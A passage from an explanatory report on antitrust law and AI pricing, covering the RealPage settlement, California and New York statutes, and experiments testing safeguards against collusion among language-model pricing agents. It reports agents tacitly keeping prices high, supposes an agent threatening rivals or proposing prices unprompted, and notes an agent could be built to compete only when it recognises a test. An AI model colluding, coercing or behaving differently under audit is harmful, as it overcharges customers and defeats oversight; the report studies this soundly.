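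| Agents agreed on a price in messages, and no person knew | Argued: civil liability is plausible, criminal liability unlikely | Argued, but the Commission's guidelines support liability |
| Agents only watched public prices | Settled: no violation of Section 1. Argued: Section 5, if a firm meant to lead prices up | Largely settled: no concerted practice without contact |
| One vendor supplied the agents, and the firms knowingly joined a plan to coordinate prices | Settled: the firms and the vendor are liable. Argued: what proves that they joined | Settled: the firms and the vendor are liable |
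| One vendor supplied the agents, and only the vendor knew of the coordination | Argued: the firms are probably not liable, and the vendor's position is unclear | Argued: it depends on what the firms could have foreseen |

An agent might also propose a price to a competitor and receive no answer. An unanswered proposal is not an agreement under Section 1, but the FTC has long treated an invitation to fix prices as a violation of Section 5. In 2010 it accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting its competitor Budget to raise rates, and U-Haul settled without admitting a violation. The FTC relied on evidence of what U-Haul's chief executive had intended. It would not have such evidence if an agent had written the proposal unprompted.

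In Europe, the shop that received the proposal could also be liable. Under *Eturas*, a court may presume that a firm took part if it knew about such a message and didn't distance itself from it. But if only the firm's agent read the message, the court would have to decide whether the firm knew. If an employee's knowledge counts as the firm's, the Commission could argue that an agent's should too. A shop could reduce the risk by having its agent reject any proposal about prices and report it to a person.

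Agents from one vendor may not need to send messages. Suppose the vendor runs a single system that sets the price of the coffee grinder for all three shops. It could choose $49.99 for each in one calculation, and the logs would show no proposal or acceptance. *Gibson* left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outsider binding control over its prices. If each shop had handed over that control knowing that the others had done the same, a court could infer an agreement from the contracts.

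## What do the settlements, statutes and technical safeguards require?

If a court inferred an agreement among the three shops, it would have to decide what they and their vendor must change. The most detailed model so far is the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage. A North Carolina judge has approved it, according to WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station. Several states and cities have also passed laws on pricing software, and researchers have begun to test safeguards on pricing agents.

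### The limits on RealPage's data

The judgment that RealPage agreed to distinguishes between training the software's models and "runtime operation", when the software uses them to recommend a rent at a particular building.

RealPage may no longer use nonpublic data from other owners' buildings at runtime. AIRM therefore has to compare a landlord's rent with advertised rents nearby, not with the rents tenants actually pay. The judgment counts a rent as public if a landlord would quote it to anyone who plausibly claims to be looking for an apartment.

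There are two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of records, RealPage can use data from another owner's building, but only if the first building's owner has no comparable data and the other building is in a different metropolitan area. RealPage can't use the same records for competing buildings. It can also make limited use of surveys it conducted before 30 September 2024, but it can't conduct new ones to help set rents.

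RealPage can still train its software on other landlords' nonpublic records if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. The Justice Department explains that 12 months is the most common lease length and that only about 7 percent of leases are longer. The software can use old records to model how tenants tend to behave without revealing what competitors charge now. RealPage can use the rents themselves to train only one model, which predicts whether tenants will renew after receiving an offer.

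The software's three existing models also can't learn geographic effects narrower than a state, and new models can learn only nationwide ones. This should prevent RealPage from using competitors' records to build a model of one local market, since the Justice Department reasons that states tend to be larger than local rental markets. Rhode Island is an exception, because the Providence metropolitan area covers the whole state and part of Massachusetts.

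### The redesigned features

Limits on data would not have fixed features that favoured higher rents whatever data they used. The judgment therefore changes those features too.

| Feature | How it worked | What the judgment requires |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-accept | RealPage supplied default limits | Each landlord sets its own limits |
| Governor | Favoured increases over cuts | The same percentage limit in both directions, chosen by the landlord |
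| Price floor | No recommendation below the peers' lowest rent | Landlords can let rents go as far below the range as above it |
| Revenue protection | Could aim to fill fewer apartments | No reduction in the target, except for rounding |
| Sold-out mode | Recommended the peers' highest rent | Uses only the building's own information |

If a landlord lets the software go 5 percent above a $2,000 ceiling, to $2,100, the landlord must also be able to let it go 5 percent below a $1,600 floor, to $1,520. RealPage also can't reward landlords for accepting recommendations, make recommendations hard to reject, or give its own staff incentives to get them accepted. Its user meetings can no longer cover pricing strategies.

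The rule on revenue protection may sometimes be too strict, because even a landlord acting alone can earn more by leaving an apartment empty. The software can no longer lower its occupancy target in such cases, although the landlord can still reject its recommendations.

A monitor chosen by the government will check compliance for three years, or up to four and a half if the government extends the term. RealPage pays for the monitor, who can inspect the company's code, interview its staff and see how it trains its models. But the monitor's reports are confidential, so tenants and economists can't use them to judge whether the settlement worked. The judgment lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four. During the first five years, the government can ask the court for stronger terms if the existing ones haven't fixed the problem.

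### Does the settlement ask too little or too much?

The American Antitrust Institute (2026) argued in *Closing Costs*, its comment on the settlement, that RealPage could still help landlords coordinate. It was concerned first about data that landlords enter themselves. A landlord could collect its competitors' lease projections and type them into the software, which could use them to recommend that landlord's rents. The competitors might break the law by handing over the projections, but the government would have to discover the exchange. The judgment limits the harm by barring RealPage from using such data for training or passing it to another landlord.

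The institute also found the definition of a competitor's property ambiguous. On one reading, RealPage could keep using every client's data and would lose only data from landlords that don't use its pricing software. The institute thought other parts of the text supported the stricter reading, and the Justice Department's explanation clearly adopts it. The judgment also requires courts to interpret its terms in light of their purpose, so RealPage would take a large risk by relying on the looser reading.

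The more serious objection is that landlords would still share a set of pricing rules. Lee Hepner, quoted in Common Dreams, put it more bluntly: "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" Suppose RealPage recommended a 20 percent increase to every landlord in a city, raising an $1,800 rent to $2,160. Landlords who expected their competitors to receive similar advice might feel safe charging $1,980, without seeing any private data. Each would still be tempted to undercut the others, so the increase might not last. But Calder-Wang and Kim's results for LRO, which relied mainly on public rents, suggest that the concern is reasonable.

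The settlement could also make the software slower to recommend lower rents when demand falls. The institute pointed out that a model trained on old, statewide records may be slower to detect a drop in one city. In 2009, landlords with pricing software cut rents faster than others, and tenants could lose some of that benefit in the next slump. RealPage can still train on current local data if it is public, which reduces this risk but also leaves more room for coordination.

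In its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), the Justice Department considered eight comments and stood by the settlement. RealPage welcomed the settlement, and its lawyer said the judgment would "bless" the legality of its product changes, The Real Deal (2025) reported. That may encourage other vendors to copy those changes, although the judgment binds only RealPage and doesn't declare similar products lawful.

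Some landlords accepted stricter terms than RealPage did. Willow Bridge's proposed judgment forbids it to use a vendor's model trained on other landlords' nonpublic data, however old. Pinnacle, another of the six landlords in the federal case, agreed to a similar rule in September 2026, according to the Justice Department. But Willow Bridge can still use any product that meets RealPage's looser terms, so the stricter rule may add little protection in practice.

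Both landlords also promised not to agree with a competitor to use a particular pricing product. This promise addresses the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy (the agreement among competitors), which the rules about software can't address.

### California, New York and the cities

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, including software, that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price" or another commercial term. The definition does not distinguish between public and nonpublic data.

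Using such an algorithm is legal by itself, but the statute forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy or while coercing another person to adopt the price it recommends. California's antitrust law probably covered the first case already. The second prohibition is broader because it doesn't require an agreement.

The statute doesn't define coercion. A vendor would probably break the law by cutting off landlords who rejected its prices, but probably not by merely urging them to accept. RealPage's old practice of taking disputes to a property manager's superior falls between the two.

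Assembly Bill 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A plaintiff must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but doesn't have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. Crenshaw had reached the same conclusion under federal law when he refused to dismiss the renters' case against RealPage. The change wouldn't have helped the California renters who sued Yardi, because their case was already past the pleading stage when the source code contradicted their allegations.

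New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, covers only rental housing but goes further there. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which has three parts:

- collecting rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords
- analysing that information, including by training an algorithm on it
- recommending rents, occupancy levels or other lease terms

Under New York's law, a landlord that sets rents on such software's advice, knowingly or with reckless disregard, counts as having made an unlawful agreement. Tenants therefore don't need the kind of evidence of an agreement among landlords that courts have required under the Sherman Act. The law also has no exception for public or old data, so RealPage's software could comply with the federal settlement by training on year-old leases and still perform a coordinating function in New York.

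San Francisco's ban, like the federal settlement, targets competitors' nonpublic data. Connecticut's statewide ban, which began in January 2026, does the same.

RealPage has challenged some of these laws in court. In April 2025 it sued Berkeley, California, over the city's ban, and that November it sued New York's attorney general. It argued that its recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment.

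A law against price-fixing isn't unconstitutional merely because competitors use words to make the agreement. RealPage's free-speech argument is stronger against a law that bans advice based on public listings, since a landlord might follow that advice without agreeing with a competitor on prices. A ban on pooling private leases is easier to defend because it restricts an exchange of information between competitors. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a price recommendation from software is protected speech.

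### Do these rules fit pricing agents?

Suppose two of the coffee-grinder shops build their pricing agents on the same general-purpose language model. Each shop writes its own prompt, and each agent looks up the other shop's posted price every morning. California's definition, read literally, seems to cover the model, because two firms use it and it uses competitor data to set prices.

The shops could answer that the method is the whole agent, including its prompt, tools and input records, and that they don't share those. This argument has some merit, because different prompts can lead the same model to set very different prices. It would be weaker if both shops had bought a ready-made agent from one vendor and changed only the product's name and cost.

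Whether the model is a common pricing algorithm may matter less than it first appears, because even if it is, the shops break the statute only if they conspire or one coerces another person. If their agents merely watch each other and settle on $49.99, there is no conspiracy. If one shop's agent threatens to sell at cost until the other adopts $49.99, that might be coercion, and a court would have to decide whether the shop is responsible for a threat that nobody at the shop told the agent to make.

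The landlord settlements treat general-purpose software differently. Willow Bridge's judgment defines a revenue management product as software that generates or recommends rents, and excludes "general purpose spreadsheet software like Microsoft Excel". A language model is also general-purpose, but unlike a spreadsheet, it can generate a rent without a formula chosen by the landlord. A court would therefore probably treat a language model as a revenue management product once a landlord asked it for rents.

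The judgment would then require the vendor to certify that the product met the data rules. The developer of a general-purpose model might struggle to do that, since it would have to know whether its enormous body of training text included any other landlord's private records.

| Rule | Where it applies | Does it reach agents that only read public prices? |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | RealPage's rental products | Mostly no, although the rules on features still apply |
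| California's AB 325 | Every industry | Yes, but only with a conspiracy or coercion |
| New York's law | Rental housing | Possibly, if reading public listings counts as collecting rents from landlords |
| San Francisco's ban | Rental housing | No |

The gap matters because language-model agents in experiments have reached high prices without seeing any private data except their own results. A regulator that only stopped such agents from pooling data could fail to address the cause of the high prices.

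The rules on features are also hard to apply to these agents. A monitor who reads RealPage's code can find the instruction that lowers the number of apartments the software aims to fill. A language model may avoid price cuts without any such instruction, and a small edit to its prompt may change whether it does so.

### What happened when researchers tried safeguards

Abdullah Garra tested three safeguards in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents competed in the same simulated market as the GPT-4 agents, with the same two prompts. The first prompt warned against undermining profitability, and the second mentioned the benefits of undercutting. Each combination had seven runs of 300 rounds.

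- **A warning.** The prompt told agents that someone was monitoring the market.
- **Expected damages.** A simulated regulator deducted money from the profits of sellers that kept their prices above the competitive level. The agents saw only the reduced profit and didn't know the formula.
- **An extra seller.** A third seller joined the market and chose its prices at random around the old competitive price.

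The table shows average prices over the last 50 rounds.

| Safeguard | First prompt | Second prompt | Competitive price | Runs above it, first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 | 0 of 7 |

With the first prompt and no safeguard, customers paid about 26 cents more than the competitive price. The warning reduced this overcharge to 11 cents, and the expected damages reduced it to about 4 cents. With the second prompt, the agents already charged less than the competitive price, and both safeguards raised their prices slightly. The size of these effects is still uncertain because the main statistical tests compare the two prompts under each safeguard, not each safeguard with the original market.

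To calculate damages, the regulator kept a running total of each seller's overcharges. If the total was $50 and the simulated chance of detection that round was 2 percent, the regulator subtracted $1 from the profit the agent saw. Both the overcharges and the chance of detection rose with prices. With the first prompt, the deductions averaged about 5 percent of profit over the last 50 rounds. The agents' notes contained no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator, so they seem to have responded simply because high prices had become less profitable.

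A real regulator would find this hard to copy because it would need a good estimate of the competitive price, which the experiment could calculate exactly, and because firms often pay damages years after the overcharge. A firm could instead subtract its expected legal costs from the profit it reports to its agent. But it has little reason to do so if it doesn't expect to be caught, or if its agent's tacit coordination is lawful.

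The extra seller had the largest effect, partly because another competitor normally lowers prices. Its arrival reduced the competitive price from $1.47 to $1.38, but the agents charged even less than that. Garra acknowledges that this safeguard requires a real market participant. Somebody would have to supply the goods, and a seller that sets prices at random might lose money.

In another experiment, an instruction to obey the law worked less well than Garra's warning. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in *Institutional AI* (2026), had pairs of language-model agents choose how much to sell in simulated markets. Some agents had no special rules, some had a prompt that forbade collusion, and some faced automatic penalties when a monitoring program found evidence of coordination. Over 90 runs of each version, the written prohibition brought no reliable improvement, but the penalties cut severe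 collusion from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent.

These results suggest that consequences work better than warnings, at least when agents can observe the consequences round by round. But instructions can also affect prices. Without any safeguard, Garra's two prompts produced prices 33 cents apart, a larger difference than the warning or the damages made. Telling an agent how a competing seller should behave may work better than telling it what not to do.

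Mixing models, removing message channels and hiding competitors' prices did not reliably restore competition in the experiments described earlier. A shop that can't see its rivals' prices may also miss chances to undercut them.

### Could agents need a certificate before they set prices?

The landlord settlements already contain a simple form of certification. If Willow Bridge wants to use another company's pricing software, it must notify the government 30 days in advance. Willow Bridge must also submit the vendor's certificate that the product meets the required data rules, unless the software comes from RealPage. Pinnacle must accept a monitor if it uses a vendor's product without the certificate its settlement requires.

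A similar system for pricing agents would need to test their behaviour as well as their data. Before a shop started using an agent, an examiner could run an investigator's tests on it, such as the forced price cut, and repeat them with a new seller entering the market.

A certificate for the language model alone would mean very little, because Garra's two prompts led the same model to very different prices. The examiner would have to test the prompt, the model and the information the agent receives together, and repeat the tests whenever the shop changed any of them. Shops that adjust their prompts every week might find this impractical unless the tests were automated.

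The tests can be cheap to run. Garra's full set of experiments cost about $100, though he used a cheap model and a very simple market. Building a convincing copy of a real market would cost far more, and the examiner would still have to guess which rivals the agent would meet. Hartline, Long and Zhang's warning about Volkswagen also applies, because a designer could make an agent compete only when it recognises the test.

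An agent's permissions would be easier to certify than its strategy. The certificate could list the data the agent can read and the people or agents it can contact, and an auditor could check the access logs against that list. A shop could give its agent public prices and the shop's own sales records, but no way to contact competitors. The agent then couldn't message a competitor to make an agreement like Trod and GB eye's, though it might still learn to keep the price at $49.99.
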